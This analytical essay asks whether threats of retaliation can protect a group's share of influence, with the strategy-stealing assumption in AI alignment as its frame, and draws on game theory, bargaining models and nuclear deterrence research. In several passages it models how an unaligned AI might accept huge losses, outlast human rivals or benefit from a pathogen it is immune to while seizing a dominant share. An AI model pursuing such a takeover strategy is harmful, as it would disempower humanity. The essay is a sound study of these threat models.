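Now suppose the attacker and the victim each hold 40 units of resources and the bystanders hold 20. If the attack destroys 90 percent of the victim's resources, retaliation has to destroy more than 60 percent of the attacker's to leave the attacker with a smaller share than it started with. If retaliation destroys 90 percent, the attacker and the victim have 4 units each and the bystanders have 20, so the attacker's share falls from 40 percent to about 14 percent.

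The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of bystanders, with two equal combatants and an attack that destroys 90 percent of the victim's resources. The last column shows the probability of disarming the victim above which an attack raises the attacker's share on average. This threshold holds if attacking uses up no resources and a victim with weapons left always destroys 90 percent of the attacker's resources.

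| Bystanders' share | Attacker's share before the war | Damage to the attacker needed to lower its share | Attacker's share if both combatants lose 90% | Chance of disarming the victim needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 45% | 74% | 24% | 41% |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 5% | 74% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 90% |

Even bystanders with few resources can make an attack much less attractive. Without bystanders, any chance of disarming the victim is enough to make an attack worthwhile, but if they hold a tenth of the world's resources, the attacker needs a 41 percent chance.

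Small victims also benefit from having many bystanders. Suppose the attacker holds 40 percent, the victim 5 percent and the bystanders 55 percent. If the attack destroys 90 percent of the victim's resources, retaliation that destroys 8 percent of the attacker's is enough to bring the attacker's share below 40 percent. The attacker also has little to gain, since an unanswered strike would raise its share only to about 42 percent.

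The figures may understate the danger to the attacker, because they assume bystanders take no action. In the 40–40–20 case, the attacker starts with twice as many resources as the bystanders and ends with a fifth as many. Bystanders it could have intimidated before the war may now be able to conquer it. They may also welcome the war, since it raises their share from 20 percent to 71 percent.

But they help deter the attacker only if they escape the damage. If the war destroys a fraction *s* of their resources as well, the condition becomes

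r > (bd + ks) / (b + k)

If everyone loses 90 percent of their resources, an attacker that held 40 percent of the total still holds 40 percent. An attacker that cares only about its share therefore benefits from harm to bystanders, and may prefer a weapon whose effects spread, such as a pathogen to which it is immune. It could also attack every rival at once, but it would then have to disarm all of them or face retaliation from several directions. For retaliation to deter the attacker, the bystanders must also be independent of it. If they are allies that would share their resources with the attacker, they count as part of its side, and there are again only two parties.

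### Damage that grows back

A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* thought an AI could accept losing 99 percent of its own side to eliminate its enemy, because it can have backups and its infrastructure can be spread out so that some of it is likely to survive an attack.

An actor that loses 99 percent of its resources has to multiply what remains by 100 to recover, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. If its resources double every year, recovery takes about 6.6 years. If they double every 20 years, which is roughly 3.5 percent annual growth, it takes about 133 years. An AI that could build factories with robots might grow much faster than 3.5 percent a year.

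A patient attacker may hardly care about the delay. Christiano thinks delays of decades barely change the resources available in the long run. Many stars burn for billions of years, and a seven-year delay is less than a hundred-millionth of one billion years. If the attacker expects to own everything afterwards, threatening to destroy its current factories is a weak deterrent.

But an attacker that regrows its resources does not necessarily regain its share. Suppose the AI starts with 40 of the world's 100 units of resources, wipes out a rival with another 40, and loses 99 percent of its own, while bystanders keep their 20. The AI now has 0.4 units, or about 2 percent of the total. If everyone's resources double every year, the AI regains its original 40 units in less than seven years but still has only 2 percent of the total. If the AI's resources double every year but the bystanders' double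 only every two years, the AI catches up with them after about 11 years, provided they leave it alone that long.

The commenter's argument therefore depends on the attacker completely destroying its enemy and having no other competitors. The argument is very strong in that case, because with *d* equal to one and no bystanders, the attacker's share falls only if r > 1, which is impossible. Its share rises to 100 percent unless retaliation destroys the attacker completely.

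The essay's author replied that actors differ in how easily others can threaten what they value. The author described this in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. An actor that cares mainly about the future, can rebuild easily and tolerates risk needs only a fairly small lead before it will strike. An actor that values what it already has, as states value their civilians, needs to be so far ahead that it could win with almost no losses. The author expected that a democratic United States would not try to overpower China with new weapons unless it was almost certain to avoid a catastrophic response.

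This is a good reason to think retaliation will deter most human governments. They and their citizens care about near-term survival as well as their share in the distant future. But the author thought automation could weaken this restraint. Once a country no longer needs its civilians for production or defense, leaders who are safe from the consequences may become more willing to risk civilian lives for strategic gain. The author worried less about leaders deliberately starting a nuclear war than about leaders becoming bolder in seizing resources or bargaining at the brink of war.

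Christiano acknowledged that groups which care less than average about the long term will have less influence over it, but suggested that this might give unaligned AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value. Deterrence may further disadvantage groups that care about the present, because a group that values its living members is vulnerable to threats against them, and its rival may have nothing comparable to lose.

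### Can war shrink the future itself?

Threats might still work on a patient actor if war could damage the resources it is waiting for. Participants in the online discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* disagreed about this. One thought that if humans solved alignment almost completely, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for longtermists, people who give most weight to the distant future. Longtermists care mainly about long-run resources, and more of these for one group means less for another, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay.

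The participant who started the discussion objected that large wars could destroy or degrade a significant part of those resources, and that this possibility alone means the game isn't unit-sum. Competition might waste resources even without a war. In a simple model, two players each own half of one galaxy and use up some of it in a race for a second galaxy. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total effort. In equilibrium, each uses up half of its original resources, and they split the new galaxy equally. Each still has half of what remains, but that is only three quarters of a galaxy, when both could have had a whole one if they had agreed not to race.

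Others doubted that such a race would be so wasteful. A very small fraction of a civilization's resources might be enough to send probes at nearly the maximum possible speed, so burning more would gain little. The first participant partly agreed but replied that a player could still benefit from sending more ships, including warships. The disagreement depends on questions about physics that nobody in the discussion settled.

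Whether war can permanently destroy resources matters for deterrence because some attackers want as many resources as possible, while others simply want to be ahead. If war can destroy only things that grow back, the long-run total is fixed, and threatening either kind of attacker with ruin achieves little. If war can permanently destroy stars or galaxies, an attacker that wants as many resources as possible has a great deal to lose, even if it is extremely patient. An attacker that simply wants to be ahead would still not be deterred, because its share can stay the same when the total shrinks.

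### Extinction ends every share

Retaliation that kills everyone is an exception to this. It would leave no influence to divide, so an attacker who cares about its share should presumably value that outcome at zero.

How much an attacker fears extinction depends on what it already has. In the 40–40–20 example, a successful strike raises the attacker's share from 40 percent to 62.5 percent. If the alternative to success is extinction, an attacker who cares only about its average share will accept up to a 36 percent chance of it. By the same reasoning, the attacker from the beginning of the argument, who has 1 percent and could raise this to 50 percent by destroying most of what its rival owns, will accept up to a 98 percent chance of extinction. Finnveden made the related observation that smaller groups have less incentive to help reduce the risk of extinction, although they benefit equally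 when larger groups do so.

The threatened retaliation also has to harm the attacker. A plague that killed every human would end all human influence, but it might leave an AI with all of the influence that remained.

Fear of a common disaster makes extortion possible as well as deterrence. The online discussion about longtermists began with a game in which either A or B wins, or both lose. A gets 3 if it wins, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 if it wins and 0 otherwise. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining both. If A passes, B has the same choice. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

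B would press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 to it (0.6 × 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so it expects only 1.2 (0.6 × 2) from passing. If it pressed the button itself, it would get 1.8, but surrendering gives it 2, so it surrenders. B gets everything without anyone running any risk, because A cares about avoiding ruin and can tolerate B's victory. A can't copy B's strategy, since carrying out its own threat to press the button would leave it worse off than surrendering.

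### Why fight when both could bargain?

War wastes resources, so two rivals should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that if both sides lose something by fighting, both would have been better off agreeing to the eventual outcome in advance. The only exception he allowed at this point in the argument was a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

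Suppose that A would win a war with probability *p*, and that the winner takes everything in dispute. If fighting costs A an amount *c*_A and B an amount *c*_B, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B

Fearon illustrated this with two players dividing $100. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer peace under any split that gives each of them more than $30.

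The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of war. But when only two parties exist and each counts only its share, any share one loses goes to the other, so the costs add up to zero and the range shrinks to a single point. In the $100 example, fighting still destroys $40, but the winner holds all of the remaining $60. Each player expects a 50 percent share from war and will accept nothing less in a settlement. The only possible settlement is therefore an equal split, and both players are indifferent between that and war.

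Such a peace is fragile because no split satisfies both players if each thinks it has a 51 percent chance of winning. In Fearon's version, two equally confident players would each have to put their chances above 70 percent before no split satisfied both.

Fearon also noted that two sides can both prefer a bargain to war even when fighting does no damage, provided that both dislike risk. Suppose that each side cares only about its share, and that its satisfaction is the square root of that share. An even chance of everything or nothing is then as good as a guaranteed 25 percent, so both sides prefer any settlement that gives each more than a quarter. Fearon thought that most leaders dislike risk, with Hitler a possible exception. An AI built to maximize its average share would not dislike risk.

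Bystanders also widen the range of divisions that both combatants prefer to war. In the 40–40–20 example, the combatants together hold 80 percent before the war and less than 29 percent after both lose 90 percent of their resources. The bystanders hold the rest. If the combatants expect this outcome, the range includes any division of their 80 percent that gives each more than about 14 percent.

### Patience can defeat a bargain

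Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that because fighting is costly, there is always a bargain that both sides prefer to war, even when attacking first brings a large advantage. The bargain is useful only if both sides can keep to it, but no authority can enforce it, and a group that becomes stronger may demand more. Large, rapid shifts in power are therefore dangerous.

Powell used the lead-up to the Second World War to criticize the idea that states fight only because they misjudge each other. Britain and France made growing concessions in the 1930s, partly because they did not know how much Hitler wanted. Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of how much he wanted. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

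Powell also described a reason for war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may go to war to try to end a threat rather than pay to deter it forever. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argued that the rewards of war can compound if gaining an advantage today makes it easier to gain another tomorrow. Neither argument assumes that anyone cares about relative position for its own sake.

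McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, worked out what this means for patient actors. In their model, two rivals compete for a prize in every round and must pay for arms as long as both exist. War destroys part of the prize once, but it removes the loser permanently, so the winner takes every later prize and no longer needs arms. Let *L* be the amount that war destroys, *E* the two sides' combined spending on arms per round, and δ the weight that each gives to the next round compared with this one. War is better for both sides, on average, whenever

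δ > L / (E + L)

Greater patience therefore makes war more attractive. This reverses a familiar result about repeated games, in which people who expect to meet again cooperate because each can punish the other later. That result doesn't apply here because war can eliminate the rival who would do the punishing.

The experiment tested this with 72 participants recruited through a student laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. The prize was 100 points, arms cost each player 30 points per round, and conflict destroyed 30 points. If both players in a pair chose to split the prize, each earned 20 points per round. If either chose conflict, a random draw picked the winner. The loser got nothing after the first round. The formula predicts conflict when δ is above one third, and the experimenters represented δ by the chance that the game would continue after each round.

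Participants chose conflict 27 percent of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, 63 percent when the chance of another round was 50 percent, and 66 percent when it was 75 percent. Either player could force a conflict alone, so the proportion of pairs that settled peacefully fell from 51 percent to 13 percent and then 8 percent. In an experiment where one side's bargaining power declined over time, Tingley also found that a longer future can lead to worse results.

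The laboratory rules made conflict attractive by guaranteeing that the winner would never face a rival again and by fixing the damage at 30 points. Retaliation could do far more harm. Rearranging the formula shows how much it would have to do:

L ≥ δE / (1 − δ)

If arms cost 60 points per round, a one-time loss of 180 points makes peace at least as good as war when δ is 0.75. When δ is 0.99, the loss must be 5,940 points, more than the prize is worth over 59 rounds. The required loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so no fixed amount of damage deters an actor that is patient enough.

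Deterrence is easier when the two sides spend less on arms. If together they spent only 2 points per round, a loss of 198 points would be enough to deter an attack even at δ = 0.99, because the victor would save so little by eliminating its rival. The amount of damage may also depend on how well armed the two sides are. *The Costs of Conflict*, which reports an experiment based on McBride and Skaperdas's work, argues that cooperation is more likely when damage depends on arms. Such damage is closer to retaliation than a fixed loss is, since the victim's weapons cause it.

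An actor that is patient, indifferent to risk and interested only in its share has little reason to fear losing people or factories it can replace. If it has only one rival, the waste of war gives it no reason to bargain either. Retaliation can still deter it if undamaged bystanders would keep the share it lost to them, or if there is a large enough chance that it would not survive. For an actor that starts with almost nothing, that chance would have to be close to certainty.

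## Does deterrence protect a group's share, or only its survival?

Even if the threat of retaliation prevented every attack, a group's share of influence could still shrink. A rival may grow faster, or it may take things too small to be worth a war. Christiano hoped that humans who start with 99 percent of the world's resources would keep about 99 percent. If they lived in peace for centuries and ended up with 1 percent, they would have survived, but the strategy-stealing assumption would have failed.

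### Why protection does not track size

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, a group with twice the resources can expect about twice the influence. The protection a group gets from threatening retaliation doesn't scale this way. A small group may be as safe as a large one, or it may have no protection at all.

France is the standard example of a weak state that set out to deter a strong one. *French Nuclear Forces* (Hyland, 1985) describes its doctrine of proportional deterrence, under which a weak state can deter a strong one if it can do the strong state more damage than conquering the weak one would be worth. According to *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* (Fried), President Charles de Gaulle, who created the French nuclear force, said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake."

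The break-even formula gives the same result. Suppose an attack uses none of the attacker's resources, has an even chance of disarming the victim, and otherwise brings certain retaliation. To deter it, a victim worth 5 units to the attacker has to threaten a little more than 5 units of damage, and a victim worth 40 a little more than 40. The attacker's wealth matters only because it can buy a better chance of disarming the victim.

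This reasoning supports minimum deterrence, which means keeping only enough weapons to do unacceptable damage after suffering a first strike. France calls this strict sufficiency. Fried writes that France has never sought parity with other nuclear powers, and that it has always had at least one missile submarine on patrol since the 1970s. But the minimum depends on what rivals build. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and said that France would no longer disclose how many it has. Fried thought this might be quietly eroding strict sufficiency.

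North Korea is a more extreme case. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, but only a limited ability to make it do things it strongly opposes. In his view, contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves," meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. A small state can win such a contest when its survival is at stake. But North Korea's weapons don't increase its share of the three countries' combined economic resources, which remains only about a thousandth.

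Very small groups may not have enough resources for even a minimum deterrent. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources and a force able to survive a first strike takes at least 2 units to build. A group with 40 units would use a twentieth of its resources, a group with 4 units would use half, and a group with 1 unit couldn't build the force. If only the first two groups build it, the group with 4 units is safe, but its share of the world's resources left for other purposes falls from 4 percent to about 2 percent, while the larger group's share stays close to 40 percent.

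### Altruists and optimizers

The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that retaliation could protect generous people from richer and more ruthless rivals. Its author expects advanced AI to make extremely destructive weapons cheap. The author argues that mutual assured destruction breaks down as more actors arm themselves, so a few governments would have to keep these weapons from everyone else. Most people would then depend on a handful of decision-makers. But if machines made goods and labor abundant, a few altruists among those decision-makers could give everyone a very good life while giving up little themselves.

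The altruists might not last. Other decision-makers, whom the author calls optimizers, might want the resources that ordinary people consume, for example to settle more galaxies or to compete for status. Since optimizers use no resources on welfare, they might outcompete the altruists and take over. The author replies that the United States doesn't take over North Korea because a nuclear exchange would do too much damage. An altruist with an offense-dominant weapon could likewise commit to using it if the optimizers tried to seize control. The author thinks superintelligent systems could verify and uphold such commitments, so nobody would have to rely on a human decision in the moment.

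This argument works only if the altruists' weapons can survive a first strike and the optimizers mind the damage from retaliation. An optimizer that cares only about its share of influence may not mind that damage.

There must also be at least one altruist among the few who hold the weapons. If five people hold them and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being an altruist, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is. But the five may have risen through the same struggle for power, and if that struggle favors ruthless people, all five may be optimizers.

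Even if the threat works, it only stops the optimizers from attacking. Suppose both sides start with equal resources. The optimizers grow by 30 percent a year, and the altruists grow by 27 percent because they spend a tenth of their gains on welfare. After a century, the altruists have about 9 percent of the total. They could avoid most of this loss by instead spending a fixed amount, which would become a smaller part of their budget as they grew richer.

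The author accepted that wealth inequality would probably be many orders of magnitude greater than it is today. The author's standard was whether the people at the bottom had enough to live comfortably. By that standard the argument may succeed, since a tiny share of an enormous economy could support everyone. But it gives no reason to expect the altruists, or the people they support, to keep their share of influence.

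### Losing a share one slice at a time

A rival that doesn't dare to attack can still take resources in small pieces. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines this method as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli changes the situation first and leaves the adversary to decide whether to reverse it. The term "salami tactics" goes back at least to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had got his rivals to slice off ever larger parts of their own party like salami.

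In the article's model, one side chooses whether to take something, and its rival then chooses whether to accept the loss or retaliate. The rival should accept the loss if it would lose more by retaliating than the influence it can expect to save, now and later. Suppose B has 40 units and A repeatedly takes 2 percent of whatever B has left. B first loses 0.8 units. If B would lose 36 units in a nuclear war, it has no reason to start one over 0.8. But after A has done this 35 times, B has fewer than 20 units left.

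Foresight helps B only if it has a less damaging response than nuclear war. If B knew from the start that A would take all 35 slices, it would have about 20 units at stake, still less than it would lose in a nuclear war. But it would be worth giving up 5 units for sanctions or a limited military response with an even chance of stopping A for good. According to *Salami Tactics*, an aggressor therefore has reason to persuade its victim that each slice is the last. The aggressor also does better if retaliation would badly hurt the victim, if its own move takes little effort and is hard to reverse, and if one gain creates opportunities for the next. The article's examples of these conditions are the American annexation of Florida in the early nineteenth century and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine. It also cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been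 about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by threats.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a country with a large lead in AI might use the same method. It could build overwhelming conventional forces and then demand one concession at a time. It could also use small, deniable automated attacks to slow a rival's industry and military research. But nobody can say exactly when a demand becomes serious enough to provoke nuclear retaliation. A leader might tolerate a great deal and then overreact to a minor provocation.

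France tries to exploit this uncertainty by refusing to say exactly which interests it would use nuclear weapons to defend. Fried explains that the ambiguity makes it harder for an adversary to stay safely below the threshold. The French president may also order a single nuclear warning strike to show that the adversary has crossed it. This doctrine may discourage an adversary from taking large slices, but a threat of nuclear war over a fishing boat would be hard to believe however vague the doctrine was.

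NATO faced the same problem under its doctrine of massive retaliation. Diploweb's *Nuclear deterrence* recounts that concern about rivals getting around the nuclear threat led the alliance to adopt flexible response in the early 1960s. This doctrine gave it options short of all-out nuclear war, but those options require troops, ships and aircraft as well as missiles, so they reduce the savings that made retaliation attractive.

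### The stability-instability paradox

Some theorists think a secure deterrent makes smaller conflicts more likely. If neither side can win a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a conventional one. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) traces this idea, called the stability-instability paradox, to Basil Liddell Hart in 1956 and Glenn Snyder in 1965. During the Cold War, it led American strategists to worry that the Soviet Union would feel confident enough to invade Western Europe. Many therefore wanted to raise the chance that a conventional war there would become nuclear.

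The Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* uses the paradox to explain why India and Pakistan could fight in 2025 without using nuclear weapons. Each could deter threats to its survival, but neither could credibly threaten a nuclear strike over lesser interests, because the other would strike back with its own nuclear weapons. The two countries had also fought the Kargil War in 1999, a year after Pakistan tested its first bomb. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling* also cites the conflicts of 2025 as evidence that nuclear stability encourages limited wars.

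A few striking cases can't show that nuclear weapons made such fighting more common. E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* cites a statistical study of pairs of states from 1945 to 2000, in which Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly more or less likely than other pairs to engage in low-level conflict. The article also compares cases from 1954 to 2010. Only the Kargil War fitted the theory, and experts disagree about whether it does.

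This evidence counts against the paradox, but a group could still lose part of its share. Bell and Miller's result suggests that nuclear weapons fail to prevent small conflicts, even if they don't encourage them, and a group can lose ground in such conflicts.

Small conflicts do carry some nuclear risk, because they can escalate by accident. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, built a model in which a conventional war can end at any moment in victory for one side or in a nuclear exchange that neither intended. If *p* is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, then

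chance of a nuclear exchange = n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

Here *n* measures how accident-prone the situation is, and α measures how quickly conventional wars end. Evenly matched wars last longest, so they leave the most time for accidents. If *n* and α are equal, the chance of a nuclear exchange is 20 percent when the sides are evenly matched (*p* = 1/2), but about 8 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning.

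A group that falls behind in conventional forces may therefore lose some of the protection that the fear of accidents gave it, because its rival can win quickly, leaving less time for an accident. Schram used this reasoning to help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so decisively. The model also shows why nuclear weapons don't always save money on conventional forces. The risk of escalation can deter an attacker, but it can also make the defender less willing to fight, and the defender may then need more conventional forces to convince the attacker that it would resist.

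### Falling behind in peacetime

A group can lose most of its share without losing anything it owns. Suppose two groups start with 50 units each, and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 30 percent. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses 30 percent a year as the threshold above which growth of the world economy is explosive.

| Years | Slow group's resources | Fast group's resources | Slow group's share |
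|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 | 58 | 186 | 24% |
| 10 | 67 | 689 | 9% |
| 20 | 90 | 9,502 | 1% |

After ten years the slow group is about a third richer than it was, but its share has fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent. Nobody has destroyed or seized anything, so the group has nothing to retaliate against. It could threaten war unless its rival stopped growing, but that would be extortion rather than deterrence.

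Under the strategy-stealing assumption, the slow group could have adopted its rival's technology and methods and grown just as fast, so the two would have stayed equal. The example therefore applies only where something prevents the slow group from catching up, such as a lack of computer chips or a rival that guards its discoveries. Deterrence may give the slow group time to catch up, but it doesn't remove the obstacle.

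Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a case in which a size advantage alone might be enough. If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise with its size. In the simplest version of the model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has size

Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

at time *t*, where *k* is a constant. Suppose that two countries with 60 and 40 units grow in this way and don't trade. By the time the larger has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller has reached only 100, and its share has fallen from 40 percent to 14 percent. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller has about 118, or 2 percent.

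Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. Trade also changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. A country with less than half of world output could not outgrow all the others if they traded with one another. Even a country with more than half might fail if others copied its technology, as Japan and China did while catching up with the United States. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It could then make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

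Deterrence can even help the country that is pulling ahead. A commenter on an online copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start in AI and the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. A survivable nuclear force would discourage them from attacking. In the example above, the slow group expects its share to fall to 9 percent within ten years. If it cared only about that share, it would prefer an immediate war that gave it a 20 percent chance of taking everything. By ruling out that war, the fast group's deterrent protects its future gains as well as what it already has.

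*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that something like this could happen to Russia, which has a huge and varied nuclear arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. If the United States and China built factories that could reproduce themselves, Russia's economic influence, including what it gets from oil, would wither. It would be left with nuclear weapons, whose influence the paper calls "binary and unreliable." The cost of the arms race contributed to the Soviet Union's political collapse, even though the United States never defeated it in war. The paper predicts that smaller nuclear states would be even more vulnerable, since they depend more on others. China has leverage over North Korea, for example, because it controls much of the country's coal and food imports.

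Winter-Levy was more skeptical about how much economic superiority can achieve. He told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares enough about. Attempts to coerce nuclear states with sanctions, cyber operations or propaganda have a very mixed record. Most of the argument about Russia is compatible with this. A nuclear state may be able to veto demands that threaten its territory or government and still have little say in who develops new technologies, sets the terms of trade or settles the solar system. Flexible influence includes a say in all of these, which Russia can't get in exchange for its warheads.

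### Whom does the deterrent protect?

A group that lacks its own deterrent may ask a stronger group for help. Extended deterrence is a threat to retaliate for an attack on someone else. South Korea, for instance, is far richer than North Korea but has no nuclear weapons, so it relies on an American promise to retaliate if it is attacked.

Promises to retaliate on an ally's behalf are hard to believe because the protector would be risking its own resources for someone else's. Suppose a protector with 40 units of resources would lose 36 of them in a nuclear war, and its ally has only 5. An attacker may reasonably doubt that the protector would fight. If the attacker puts the chance at 10 percent, the protector must threaten ten times as much damage as it would if its response were certain. The problem is worse when the attacker takes only a slice of the ally's territory. *Salami Tactics* describes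 extended deterrence as inherently fragile in conflicts that don't threaten anyone's existence.

France built its own nuclear force partly because its leaders deeply doubted the American commitment, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *French nuclear deterrence and Europe*. De Gaulle thought it had become less credible once the Soviet Union could threaten the United States in return. France's neighbors now have similar reasons to doubt France. In a March 2026 speech, Macron said French nuclear weapons would play a larger part in defending Europe and named Germany, Poland and six other countries as partners. But the French president alone would decide whether to use them, and France made no binding promise to defend anyone. Fried calls this a credibility paradox and concludes that Poland and the Baltic states have no firmer guarantee than before.

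A group that relies on a protector can also lose influence even when the protector keeps its promise. The protector can ask for military bases, favorable trade or support in other disputes, and an ally with no alternative will find it hard to refuse. The ally's resources are safe from the enemy, but it has less freedom to use them for its own goals.

A group's members are in a similar position if they don't control its weapons. A critic of *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* pointed out that North Korea's bomb protects an oppressive government whose citizens have no comparable threat to use against it. The critic thought that powerful people often want to dominate others more than they want to help them. If only a few people controlled all the dangerous weapons, everyone else might end up like North Korea's citizens.

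Ordinary members' share of the world's influence is the group's share multiplied by their portion of it. Suppose a group holds 40 percent of the world's influence and its rulers control a tenth of this. The other members then have 36 percent. If the rulers' portion rises to nine tenths, the others are left with 4 percent, even though the group still has its 40 percent and its deterrent has worked perfectly.

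The critic's remedy was to spread the power to do harm more widely. The critic argued that democracy arose because firearms let ordinary people threaten the powerful, and that cheap offense-dominant weapons could protect people in the same way. This history is doubtful, since China had gunpowder by the ninth century and remained a monarchy until 1912. Spreading such weapons would also give more people the ability to start a catastrophe, which is what the essay's author wanted to prevent.

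Ordinary people have also had some protection because rulers need workers and soldiers, but automation may end that need. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this the military version of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as machines take over the work that made them necessary. Rulers could then gain an advantage by caring less about their civilians, because rivals could no longer deter them by threatening cities. Those rulers might still retaliate for an attack on their data centers or automated factories, but accept the loss of a city to gain a larger share of influence.

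## What does the record of nuclear deterrence show?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest real test of whether retaliation can stand in for defense. Since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, no nuclear state has used a nuclear weapon against another. Deterrence may explain this, but the states may also have had no wish for a major war, or deterrence may have been weak and they were lucky.

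### Do nuclear states fight each other less?

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons, but war was far less likely when both did. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) reports that earlier work implied two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. If non-nuclear rivals fought once every 50 years, nuclear rivals would then fight once every 135 million years.

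Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, traced the number to a computational error that had inflated the deterrent effect several million times. When they repeated the analysis with methods they considered more appropriate, pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

The finding of "not significantly less likely" rests on very little data, so it doesn't show that conflict is equally likely. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, counted the pairs among 167 countries from 1954 to 2010 and rated each pair's conflict in each year from 0 (no military dispute) to 6 (a war with heavy losses). A pair that acquired nuclear weapons during the period can appear in more than one row.

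| States in the pair with nuclear weapons | Pairs | Years of observation, added together | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

In the table, pairs of states with nuclear weapons are 25 times as violent as pairs without them, but this doesn't show that the weapons cause the violence. States with dangerous enemies are the ones that build bombs, while most pairs without them, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. A fair comparison needs rivals that resemble the nuclear ones in everything except their weapons, and few exist. Bailo and Goldsmith criticized Rauchhaus's analysis for giving Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. Bell and Miller accounted for earlier conflict between the states in each pair, but their comparison still included many irrelevant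 pairs.

The small number of wars is an even bigger problem. In those 1,115 years, historians usually count only one conflict between two nuclear states as a war, the Kargil War between India and Pakistan. If the years were independent, a single war would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 200 years and one in 44,000. No statistical method can distinguish a large effect from a small one with so little data.

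To avoid bad comparisons, Bailo and Goldsmith constructed a "synthetic" pair of states for each of three rivalries. They combined other pairs whose record of conflict, taken together, resembled the real pair's before both sides had the bomb, then used the result to estimate how much conflict the rivals would have had if they had not both acquired nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan had more conflict after 1990 than their synthetic counterpart, and China and India had less after 1988. The United States and North Korea showed no clear increase after 2006, though few years of data were available. The method can't match rare events such as wars very closely, but the results suggest that the effect of nuclear weapons depends on the rivalry.

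Studies of whether nuclear weapons deter smaller attacks are somewhat more encouraging. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, although crises were about as common. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh, 2022) found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to start military disputes and were less likely to be involved in one. Bell and Miller had found more low-level conflict when only one side had nuclear weapons, but Suh argued in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* that this result depended heavily on treating all pairs of states as comparable.

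Rivals may also fight in ways these studies don't measure. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict, such as fighting through allies or armed groups, and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. A nuclear state may therefore be safer from direct attack and still lose influence in a proxy war.

### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

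If nuclear states could use threats to take whatever they wanted, a group without such weapons would soon lose its share of influence. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 for evidence of this. Compellent threats demand that the target change something, for example by withdrawing its troops. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

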